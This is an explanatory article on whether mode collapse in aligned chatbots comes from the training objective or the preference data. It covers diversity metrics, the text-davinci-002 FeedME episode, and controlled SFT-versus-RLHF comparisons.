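# Is mode collapse in aligned chatbots caused by the training objective or by the preference data?

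## What is mode collapse, and what would show that the objective or the data causes it?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts out as a *base model*, a language model that has only learned to predict text. Its developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called *post-training*, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that raters like. The assistant is far more useful than the base model but also more repetitive. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same pun, about a coffee that files a police report because it got mugged.

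ChatGPT was already repeating itself at the start of 2023. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked it for a joke a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation, and collected 1,008 jokes. Of these, 917 were repeats of the same 25 jokes. The top four, which included a scarecrow who is outstanding in his field and a tomato that saw the salad dressing, made up about half. Some of the 25 turned up more than a hundred times and others fewer than twenty, whereas random picks from a hard-coded list, which Jentzsch and Kersting had suspected, would give each joke a similar share.

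*Mode collapse* is a model's concentration on a few answers to a prompt that has many good ones. (The mode of a distribution is its most probable value.) A model that always gives 56 for seven times eight has not collapsed, because the question has only one right answer. A user can't easily spot mode collapse from one conversation. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that the typical single answer gets better after post-training, while the lost variety shows only across a large body of outputs.

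Whether a model's answers are too concentrated depends on the distribution they are compared with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divides the model's figure by that of a target distribution. A ratio above 1 is mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means that the model is more varied than the target. Random numbers are a simple example because the target is known. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. Two such calls therefore match at least about 61% of the time (0.78 squared), compared with 1% for a fair draw, so the ratio is at least about 61.

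Jokes and stories have no such target, so researchers usually compare the chatbot with its base model or with what people write. Neither comparison is perfect. The three base models that Jang and colleagues tested all failed two of the five sampling tasks, though the chatbots made from them did worse on average.

A low *temperature* can also look like mode collapse. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score; the software divides the scores by the temperature, turns them into probabilities and draws one token. Near temperature zero, it draws the top-scoring token every time, so any model repeats itself. Raising the temperature fixes this, but it barely helps with a collapsed model. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the top two options were more than 14 nats apart, which means odds above a million to one at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the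 highest the interface allows, a 14-nat gap still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, at which the software would also often draw tokens from the rest of the vocabulary.

Mode collapse also differs from *model collapse*, the decay of models trained on text that earlier models wrote. In model collapse, as Skobelev and colleagues summarise the literature, rare items drop out of the tails of the distribution. Mode collapse doesn't require training on model-written text and can appear in a single model after one round of post-training. The two may still reinforce each other. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that so much ChatGPT text now circulates online that even models without preference training end up imitating its narrowness. If so, the base model becomes a less reliable point of comparison with each year of new web text.

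### From base model to chatbot

Each stage of training has an *objective*, the quantity that training pushes up or down, and data used to compute it. The Olmo 3 family of models is a convenient example because its checkpoints and training data are public. The details below come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which studied the 7-billion-parameter versions.

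The base model learned from about 6 trillion tokens of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that follows. This objective, called cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log q(a \mid h)$, where $q(a \mid h)$ is the probability the model gives to the true next token $a$ after the text $h$. The model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so if half of the documents continue one way and half another, each continuation should get a probability of one half.

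*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps that objective but changes the data to example answers to prompts, which the model learns to imitate. People can write these examples, but developers increasingly use other models to generate them. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before it answers, two models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) supplied about 2.3 million reasoning traces. The "Instruct" version, which answers directly, had about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources.

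Developers then use *preference data*, which are ratings of answers or choices between pairs of answers to one prompt. The judges may be people or models, and a GPT model judged some of the Instruct version's 260,000 pairs. Developers can use these data to train a *reward model*, which gives a single answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 73%. The score doesn't depend on what else the model might have written, so the tenth copy of a joke gets the same score as the first.

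*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the model $\pi$ to produce answers that score highly:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model from which preference training starts. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the model stays to the reference model and the less the reward influences it. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, but its ideal solution is the same.

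Many recent pipelines end with *reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running the code or comparing the final number, so the reward doesn't depend on human taste. In Olmo 3, this stage used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty. The family also includes "RL-Zero" versions, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

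The objective in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is to imitate a distribution of text, and in every later stage it is to maximise a score.

### Measuring diversity

Diversity is a property of a set of answers, so a researcher has to sample several answers to each prompt. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16. At least five metrics for diversity are common, and they do not all measure the same thing.

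*Next-token entropy* is calculated from the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens, as $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. It is zero when one token has all the probability. A fair draw from 100 numbers has an entropy of 6.6 bits. A model that answers 42 with probability 0.78 has at most 2.2 bits, and has that much only if it spreads the rest evenly over the other 99 numbers.

Counts of distinct word sequences measure *lexical diversity*, or variety of wording, in the finished text. The simplest version takes all runs of, say, two words in the set of answers and calculates the share that are distinct. Longer texts contain more distinct sequences, so Karouzos and colleagues divide the count by the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary.

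Researchers usually measure *semantic diversity*, or variety of meaning, using *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and that model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The measure is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of answers, where distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

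The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. The recipe is to put the pairwise similarities of $n$ answers into a table, divide it by $n$, compute the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ (which then sum to 1) and take

$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), which surveys such measures, notes that the score is 1 when all the answers are identical and $n$ when all are completely dissimilar. The score is usually computed from the same embeddings as the distance measure, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Karouzos and colleagues concede this about their own results.

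Finally, answers can differ by contradicting each other. "You should take the job" and "You should not take the job" are opposite advice, but they differ by one word and may well have similar embeddings. A classifier trained on natural language inference estimates, for each pair of answers, the probability that one implies the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average the result over pairs, and subtract that average from 1. The final score is near 0 when all the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

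An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose one chatbot tells the same joke 16 times, using ten words each time and never repeating a two-word sequence. One version is "Why did the coffee call the police? It got mugged," and another is "My espresso reported a crime today: some thug mugged it." Suppose also that every pair of embeddings has a cosine of 0.95. A second chatbot tells four unrelated jokes (cosine 0) four times each, word for word.

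| Sixteen answers | Share of distinct two-word sequences | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joke, copied word for word | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| One joke in sixteen wordings | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Four jokes, four exact copies of each | 0.25 | 0.80 | 4 |

The chatbot with one joke produces the most varied word sequences of the three, but its answers have barely more than one distinct meaning. Next-token entropy could also overstate variety, since a model can split its probability between "coffee" and "espresso" while always producing the same punchline.

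Real data show the same pattern. The 1,008 jokes that Jentzsch and Kersting collected included 348 different texts. Stripping opening phrases and stray formatting left 128, and grouping rewordings of the same pun produced the list of 25 that covers nine tenths of the sample. Karouzos and colleagues found the same split on a set of creative-writing prompts. Between the base model and the finished Think model, their word-sequence measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The contradiction measure was 1.12 for the finished model, so by that measure its stories still differed. I would not rely on this figure, because the classifier compares sentences by position and two stories about different bears will contradict each other on almost any detail.

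A varied vocabulary is no evidence against mode collapse. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) considered scoring repetitive machine prose partly by how limited its vocabulary was. They dropped the idea when all 18 models they tested showed a richer vocabulary than human emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages. The human texts did not answer the same prompts, so the comparison is loose, but the models' vocabulary was richer in all 72 pairings of model and genre.

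Semantic diversity can also fall because a model has improved. If a base model gets half of its answers wrong in many different ways, training that removes those errors will lower every measure above. Karouzos and colleagues therefore recomputed diversity among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the fall in diversity. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, it accounted for 83%. Only this narrowing among correct answers fits the definition of mode collapse.

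### Two tests

Explanations of mode collapse attribute it to either the training objective or the data. On the first view, preference training maximises a score that doesn't measure variety, so it favours the best-scoring answer over a spread of good ones. On the second, raters may prefer familiar text to equally good but less usual text, a tendency called *typicality bias*, or the example answers used in SFT may already be uniform. Zhang and colleagues argue for a strong version of the data view, in which typicality bias could lead to collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation, because the bias is in the preferences themselves.

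Two experiments could distinguish these views. If the objective causes mode collapse, changing it while keeping the data fixed should restore diversity. The change might be a larger $\beta$, a different penalty, or *distribution matching*, which trains the model to reproduce a target spread of answers. If the data cause it, diversity should return when a researcher keeps the objective and changes the data, for instance by balancing the preference pairs for typicality or collecting examples from more sources.

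Both experiments need a check on quality, since skipping post-training would also restore diversity, along with the base model's faults. The models being compared must also start from the same checkpoint, which is hard to arrange. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 come close to a test of the data, because they went through the same sequence of methods with different data. But Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct changes to the data for future work. The RL-Zero versions drop the example answers and the preference pairs, but they drop the SFT and DPO objectives at the same time.

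Even clean experiments may not identify a single cause, because the data and the objective can act together. Suppose the reference model tells two equally good jokes equally often, and raters' slight preference for the more familiar one gives it a reward advantage of 0.1. The ideal RLHF solution multiplies each joke's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, then rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, the familiar joke makes up 73% of the answers. With $\beta = 0.02$, it makes up 99.3%, and there is about a 90% chance that sixteen requests will all return it.

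In that last case, removing the raters' bias returns the split to 50/50, which seems to show that the data caused the collapse. Keeping the bias but raising $\beta$ to 1 gives a 52/48 split, which seems to implicate the objective instead. Both test results are sound, because the data supplied a small tilt, the objective magnified it, and the collapse required both. Raising $\beta$ has a drawback that removing the bias does not, since a large $\beta$ also weakens the effect of rewards for answers that really are better.

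SFT also complicates the question because its objective is to match its data. Changing the data should therefore change the model's diversity almost by definition, and a model that reproduces a uniform set of examples has met that objective. Researchers disagree about whether the objective itself adds any narrowing. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, attribute part of the lost diversity at this stage to cross-entropy. Skobelev and colleagues answer that fine-tuning on a finite sample can leave a model either too narrow or too varied. They prove that the gap in collision probability between model $q$ and target $p$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$, so a model that nearly matches its target must have nearly the right diversity.

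The theorem gives a weaker bound for long answers than for short ones, because divergence adds up over tokens. An average gap of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens, which makes the bound 1.4. That rules nothing out, since a collision probability never exceeds 1. For survey questions, which have short answers, experiments by Skobelev and colleagues support the argument. With enough human responses as training data, plain SFT brought all four of their models close to the human level of diversity.

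More data of the same kind does not help in the same way at the preference stage because, as Skobelev and colleagues note, a larger sample gives a better estimate of whatever raters prefer, including typicality. The SFT model also usually serves as the reference model for preference training. If SFT has already narrowed the answers, a strict KL penalty keeps the model close to that narrow distribution, and raising $\beta$ cannot restore the lost variety.

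*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) proposes a third explanation, that homogeneity is already latent in base models before post-training begins. To the extent that this is true, both tests could fail to restore variety, and researchers would need to look for the cause in the base model's training text.

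## What did the collapse of text-davinci-002 show?

Much of the dispute over causes goes back to text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model that OpenAI offered through its API in 2022. In November of that year, a researcher writing as janus described the model's repetitiveness in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture. janus took the term "mode collapse" from work on generative adversarial networks, an older family of generative models that often get stuck on a few outputs. The essay's original title ended in "due to RLHF", and the case still matters to the question of causes because that explanation turned out to be wrong.

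### What janus observed

janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. To the question "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, even at temperature 1: there is no one answer, and each person has to decide. Most tokens in these replies had a very high probability, frequently above 99%. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same template. davinci's replies varied widely.

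Asking whether bugs are real is not a very good test of mode collapse, because the question has a right answer. Oddly, text-davinci-002 settled on a hedge, though the hedge was less dominant than the essay's examples suggest. A reader who re-ran the bare question found that the reply opened with "Yes" 38% of the time and with "There", usually the start of "There is no simple answer", 36% of the time. Another 12% began with "Bugs are real." When the reader asked for a clear and concise answer, more than 95% of replies were direct. The reader still agreed that the model's entropy was extremely low.

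Random numbers are a better test. When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the prompt was worded differently, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability that ranged from about 10% to about 70%. People are also bad at picking random numbers, so we should expect a model that imitates them to be somewhat biased. To get around this, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. On these prompts, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number, and in a reader's test with a six-sided die it gave the six a probability above 73%.

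The model could still give varied answers to some prompts. When janus presented the request as a session with a Python interpreter, the distribution of numbers was fairly flat, even flatter than davinci's. The same code worked much less well inside a chat. More generally, janus found that questions and instructions, the formats that OpenAI probably used in post-training, were very likely to trigger the collapse, while some other prompts still got varied answers.

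janus also edited the model's answer about bugs partway through and let it continue at temperature 0. One edit claimed that some people believe in bugs because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The continuation accommodated this claim and then ended on the original closing sentence, word for word, about how it is up to the individual to decide. After several more edits one version did escape, and concluded that bugs are probably real. janus called such endings *attractors* and had found none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

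### Was it only a lower temperature?

Raising the temperature did not bring variety back to text-davinci-002's answers, as it should have if the model was just behaving like a base model at a reduced temperature, which some people had told janus. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense, but they still followed the template until the first nonsense word. janus considered cutting the probability of the most likely tokens instead, but saw that this could not work in general. Some tokens, such as the second half of a word, should be nearly certain, so a rule that cuts every near-certain token would produce gibberish.

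Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, thought janus was reading too much into this. In his view, much of what a model learns in fine-tuning is to stick to the answer it would give at temperature zero, since that answer is the most likely to be correct. He suggested that scaling up all the scores would lead to much the same behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, though he granted that fine-tuning does something slightly more sophisticated.

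The random-number results count against the simple version of this view. Scaling up the scores is a form of *sharpening*, which replaces each probability $p$ with $p^{\gamma}$, for some power $\gamma$ above 1, and rescales. That makes the most likely answer more dominant but never changes the order. Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model gives 42 a 2% chance and 97 a 1% chance. A power of 5 makes 42 thirty-two times as likely as 97, and no power above 1 puts 97 ahead. But janus found that text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to davinci's, except that both gave 42 a high probability on many prompts. As janus noted in the essay, davinci was probably not text-davinci-002's base model. The more likely base model, code-davinci-002, had number probabilities much like davinci's, and they didn't match text-davinci-002's either.

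So sharpening alone can't explain the preference for 97. It may still explain most of the effect, because when a distribution is nearly flat, a small change in the probabilities can change the order. A slight increase in the probability of 97, followed by heavy sharpening, would produce what janus saw. janus also judged the orders from plots, without reporting a correlation.

janus's first guess had been about the data. Perhaps the fine-tuning examples contained many diplomatic answers to controversial questions, and the model had overlearned the pattern. A different prompt made janus doubt this. It was the start of a *greentext*, a story in short lines of the kind popular on the forum 4chan, told by a lawyer whom a Google engineer had hired to represent the chatbot LaMDA. text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator walk out. The training data could hardly contain many such stories, janus reasoned,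 so the collapse had to be spreading to prompts unlike anything in post-training.

That inference is weaker than it looked. When other researchers at Conjecture gave a similar prompt to davinci in 2023, six of its first ten completions also had someone leaving, and three more got stuck repeating themselves. The comparison isn't clean, because they used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model repetitive. But the result suggests that some of the walking out came from the story in the prompt.

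### The correction

janus had talked to dozens of people over several months about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. The confusion was easy to fall into. OpenAI's *InstructGPT* paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a recipe in three steps: SFT on demonstrations that labellers had written, a reward model trained on their choices between outputs, and reinforcement learning against that reward model with an algorithm called PPO. OpenAI's documentation called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model, so readers assumed that it had gone through all three steps. A note in the announcement of InstructGPT said otherwise: the versions on sale used the same human feedback but a "similar but slightly different training method".

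In late November 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models that listed text-davinci-002 as trained with "FeedME" ("feedback made easy"). This method is SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the index entries. OpenAI introduced PPO with a reward model in text-davinci-003, which it released after janus's essay.

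janus added a correction at the top of the essay and left the observations as they were. The correction also admits to some circular reasoning. The narrowness of text-davinci-002 had itself made janus more confident that OpenAI had used RLHF, because reinforcement learning was known to reduce entropy. Evidence used in this way can't then count as support for the claim that RLHF causes narrowness.

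### What training on top-rated samples does

Because SFT imitates its examples, what FeedME does to diversity depends mostly on which examples get through the rating. Suppose that a model, the sampler, gives answer $y$ to some prompt with probability $\mu(y)$, and that a rater gives this answer top marks with probability $a(y)$. Among the answers that survive, the share of $y$ is

$$p(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,a(y')}.$$

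SFT then trains the model to match this target. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives the general version, which weights each sample by its reward and minimises the cross-entropy between the model and the sampler's distribution multiplied by the reward. FeedME's rule is the case where a perfect rating gets a reward of 1 and any other rating gets 0.

If a sampler gives two answers equally often, and the first has a 50% chance of a top rating and the second a 30% chance, the top-rated answers that survive are in the ratio 5 to 3. The new model therefore gives the first answer 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%, and the chance that two independent answers match rises only from 50% to 53%. If each new model then becomes the next sampler, the odds of the first answer grow by a factor of 5/3 each round. After five rounds, the split is about 93% to 7%, and two answers match 87% of the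 time.

If raters had been equally likely to give either answer a top rating, the split would have stayed at 50/50 no matter how many times the procedure ran. This kind of filtering removes bad answers without reducing the variety of good ones, as long as raters treat the good ones alike. If raters prefer some good answers to others, each round makes the preferred ones more common in the next set of examples.

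Repeated filtering can also concentrate answers exactly as much as RLHF, without any reinforcement learning. After $n$ rounds, filtering has multiplied the sampler's original probabilities by $a(y)^n = \exp(n \log a(y))$. The ideal RLHF solution multiplies them by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Perfectly executed filtering over $n$ rounds therefore gives the same distribution as ideal RLHF with the reward $\log a(y)$ and $\beta = 1/n$. For example, five rounds match a $\beta$ of 0.2.

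Partly for this reason, people who discussed the correction disagreed about whether FeedME counts as reinforcement learning. Some argued that repeatedly rating a model's outputs and training it to imitate the best ones pushes it toward high reward. Others replied that imitation only copies whole answers that have already scored well, while many reinforcement learning methods can identify which steps led to the reward and combine them in new ways. The disagreement is partly about how to define reinforcement learning, but on the broad definition, text-davinci-002 is no longer an example of mode collapse without it.

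No source shows that OpenAI repeated FeedME in rounds like those in the example, so the 93% figure illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate for text-davinci-002. Theoretical work supports the mechanism. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on outputs that people select maximises the expected reward if the selections follow a reward model. This holds even though the model being trained never has access to the reward or the rejected outputs. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and small images, the procedure amplified the reward model's biases.

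Ferbach and colleagues also show that retraining can be stable if each round includes some real data. FeedME's human-written demonstrations were a source of such data. If half of every round's training set in the example were demonstrations, divided evenly between the two answers, the split would settle at about 61% to 39%. OpenAI hasn't published the proportion of demonstrations in FeedME's training data.

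Using a single rating for "overall quality" may also contribute to mode collapse. According to *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), repeated retraining can preserve diversity when curators apply several preferences, but diversity falls quickly when one objective dominates.

The arithmetic also makes it unlikely that the 97 came directly from raters preferring that number. If the sampler had chosen evenly among the 101 numbers from 0 to 100, a single round of filtering could raise 97 to a 10% share only if raters gave it top marks about 11 times as often as other numbers. For a 70% share, the factor would be about 230. It is hard to think of a reason raters would do this.

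A shortage of examples is a more plausible explanation. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has asked what a labeller should write when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Each demonstration contains only one number, so it takes many demonstrations to show an even spread. If the fine-tuning set had only a few such prompts, the model could have learned the particular numbers the labellers wrote. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not released the data.

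### Where the samples came from

The other possibility is that the models that produced the samples for FeedME were already biased. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, said the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had collapsed, text-davinci-002 may have learned the collapse from their samples.

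Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. They could have been RLHF models, models fine-tuned only on human demonstrations, earlier FeedME models, or some combination. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, most of the outputs that labellers compared came from supervised models, and some came from models trained with PPO. OpenAI said that the models on sale used the same human feedback data. So RLHF models may well have contributed to FeedME's samples, but probably not most of them.

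The share of examples that came from RLHF models matters because SFT passes on a bias roughly in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Suppose a tenth of the examples came from a model that always answers 97, the rest came from unbiased models, and raters had no preference between numbers. A model that matched these examples would answer 97 about 11% of the time. For that figure to reach 70%, about 70% of the relevant examples would have to come from collapsed models. A few samples from RLHF models could therefore explain text-davinci-002's weaker preferences but not its strongest ones, unless raters favoured those samples or text-davinci-002 failed to match its training data.

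If the collapsed answers did come from RLHF models, then reinforcement learning caused the collapse indirectly and SFT only passed it on to text-davinci-002. OpenAI could settle this by testing whether the earlier models favour the same answers, but it has not published such a test.

### Two models that reinforcement learning did collapse

After the correction, janus maintained that RLHF also causes mode collapse, and pointed to two *policies* (models trained by reinforcement learning). OpenAI had over-optimised both, meaning it had trained them against a reward model for so long that higher scores no longer meant better text.

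The first policy wrote summaries of forum posts. OpenAI printed samples from it in an appendix to its paper on learning to summarise from human feedback. Whatever the post was about, the summary followed the same peculiar template, with repeated misspellings such as "postponees" and the invented word "thoghtwise". One summary ended in "pls halp". The template could compress almost any request for advice, as janus noted with some admiration, but nobody would have chosen it as good prose. The policy used it everywhere because it scored well with the reward model.

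janus had the second case from Christiano by word of mouth. OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Every story it continued ended in a wedding party. It usually found a sensible way to get there, but at least once it closed the story it had been given with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The prompts all came from a collection of fiction, and OpenAI, as far as Christiano knew, did not investigate further.

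These two cases are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce mode collapse, and the wedding parties also show how. Christiano's explanation was that the sentiment model scored the continuation regardless of whether it suited the prompt, and probably rated weddings as positive with far more confidence than other happy events. The same ending therefore scored highest for every story. text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts, which makes sense if its training rewarded answers that fitted the request.

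These collapses are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, since developers usually stop training well before this point. They also don't show that the objective alone was responsible. The models converged on weddings and "thoghtwise" because of quirks in the reward models, which came from whatever data OpenAI had used to train them. The wedding case didn't require human preference data in the usual sense, because its reward measured sentiment.

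### The comparison with text-davinci-003

text-davinci-003 made it possible to compare SFT and RLHF more directly. In 2023 researchers at Conjecture gave the same prompts to code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 and measured the entropy of the next token. They used five requests for a random number. Two were janus's own, a third asked for a number "uniformly at random", and the other two imitated a Python session and a command line.

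text-davinci-002 collapsed on both of janus's prompts. text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, did not have the preference for 97. On the third prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, although text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer with a number there, which weakens the comparison. Over the set as a whole, the researchers found no consistent tendency for the base model to have the highest entropy. They concluded that the collapse janus had described was more a feature of the supervised model than of the RLHF model, and that they knew of no strong argument for expecting RLHF to cause more of it than fine-tuning does.

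Five prompts, all about random numbers, can't support a general ranking of the models. The models also differed in more than their training method. OpenAI warned that models trained by the same method might have been trained on different data, and text-davinci-003 may have gone through FeedME before PPO. The prompt format was also a problem. On a dice prompt, a reader found that text-davinci-003 gave almost no probability to the numbers 1 to 6 and more to an "X" or a blank.

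The researchers also used text-davinci-003 to argue that FeedME had not copied its collapse from RLHF models. They reasoned that if an RLHF model doesn't collapse, its samples can't have caused the collapse, so some other part of text-davinci-002's training must have. This would be convincing if text-davinci-003 had supplied the samples. But it came out later, and its lack of one favourite number is weak evidence about the older models in Leike's mix.

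The researchers attributed the result to the KL penalty in RLHF. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, and two distributions with a small KL divergence can't have very different entropies. They cautioned that their bound might be too loose to matter in practice, and it does allow considerable collapse. A model that starts by choosing uniformly among 100 numbers can move half of its probability onto the number 97 with a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats. Whether RLHF would favor that change depends on the reward and on $\beta$.

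Another problem with the argument is that the researchers described the penalty as a tie to the base model, whereas PPO starts from the supervised model in OpenAI's published recipe. If text-davinci-003 had started from a model with text-davinci-002's tendencies, a strong penalty would have preserved the 97.

The writer gwern, who had experimented widely with OpenAI's models, objected to the measurement itself. In his experience, davinci was the most varied of the three models he had used, text-davinci-002 was in the middle, and text-davinci-003 was the most repetitive. text-davinci-002 could write Japanese *waka* verse on different topics and switch to other forms. After several hours with text-davinci-003, he had no usable poems because everything read like a greeting card.

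Next-token entropy can easily miss this. A strong chess player facing a weak one may have many good moves at every turn, all of which lead to victory. Gwern thought the wedding-party model might similarly have many choices for each word while every story still reached the same party. He proposed comparing the embeddings of whole answers instead.

gwern's ranking is one user's impression, and he hadn't used code-davinci-002 enough to rank it. But the poems did have a pattern that other people could check. Sawicki and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's later chat models for verse in the style of Walt Whitman, who mostly wrote without rhyme or regular stanzas. Even with 17 of his poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the results departed from the usual rhymed style. Those models had been through RLHF. They had been through SFT as well, so the result confirms that this kind of collapse exists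 without showing which stage produced it.

The comparison's author replied that it was not meant to show that the earlier mode-collapse results were wrong, and agreed that mode collapse is hard to measure. The Conjecture team had tried OpenAI's embeddings but gave up because very similar completions were placed far apart. The author still doubted that RLHF needs special measures to prevent collapse, and cited an Anthropic paper's remark that the KL penalty may be wholly irrelevant. That remark is hard to reconcile with the team's explanation, in which the KL penalty preserves an RLHF model's entropy. They also added a note about OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which appeared after they had written up their results and showed an RLHF model that was less well calibrated and had lower entropy on its answers.

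### What follows for the two explanations

text-davinci-002 did collapse on some prompts, and OpenAI had not trained it with reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Reinforcement learning on the model itself is therefore not necessary for mode collapse, and "RLHF did it" cannot be the whole explanation. It could still be part of the explanation even for this model, if RLHF models produced enough of the samples that it learned from. The summarisation and wedding-party policies show that reinforcement learning is capable of producing collapse when developers push it far enough.

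If anything, the collapse of text-davinci-002 points towards the data. SFT has no built-in preference for the single best answer, so the model's narrowness should come from its training examples or from a poor fit to them. But raters had chosen those examples by score from the outputs of models that OpenAI had already trained towards some objective, so any narrowness in the examples may have come from that earlier objective.

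Outsiders couldn't separate the effects of the training objective from those of the data in OpenAI's models, because the training sets were secret. Soon after the 2023 comparison, OpenAI also moved to withdraw code-davinci-002. Controlled comparisons of SFT and RLHF therefore had to use models whose developers, or the researchers themselves, could document every stage of training.

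## Does diversity fall at fine-tuning or at preference training?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first controlled comparison of the two stages. They used SFT to teach LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, training it on about 120,000 posts that came with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons in which paid raters had picked the better of two summaries, and used PPO to train the SFT model against it with $\beta$ at 0.05. The RLHF model began as a copy of the SFT model, so any difference in diversity between the two arose during preference training. The comparison leaves out LLaMA itself, so it can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

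Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They measured the diversity among summaries of the same post, using the word-sequence, embedding and contradiction measures that Karouzos and colleagues later used on Olmo 3. They also measured diversity across posts, using one summary of each. A model that always summarises a given post the same way, but varies its summaries between posts, does badly only on the same-post test. OpenAI's over-optimised summariser, which used one template for every post, would do badly on both.

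RLHF summaries of the same post varied much less than SFT summaries, in both wording and meaning. Across different posts, the gap was small. The contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference in either comparison. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, another family of base models from Meta. The table gives the mean embedding distances for those models.

| OPT model size (parameters) | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Across posts, SFT | Across posts, RLHF | Across posts, best-of-64 |
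|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

After RLHF, the largest model's summaries of the same post lost nearly all their variety. Their word-sequence score fell from 0.79 to 0.07, roughly what 16 near-copies would produce. But its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's on the embedding measure. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless describe the OPT models as consistently less diverse across posts on that measure after RLHF.

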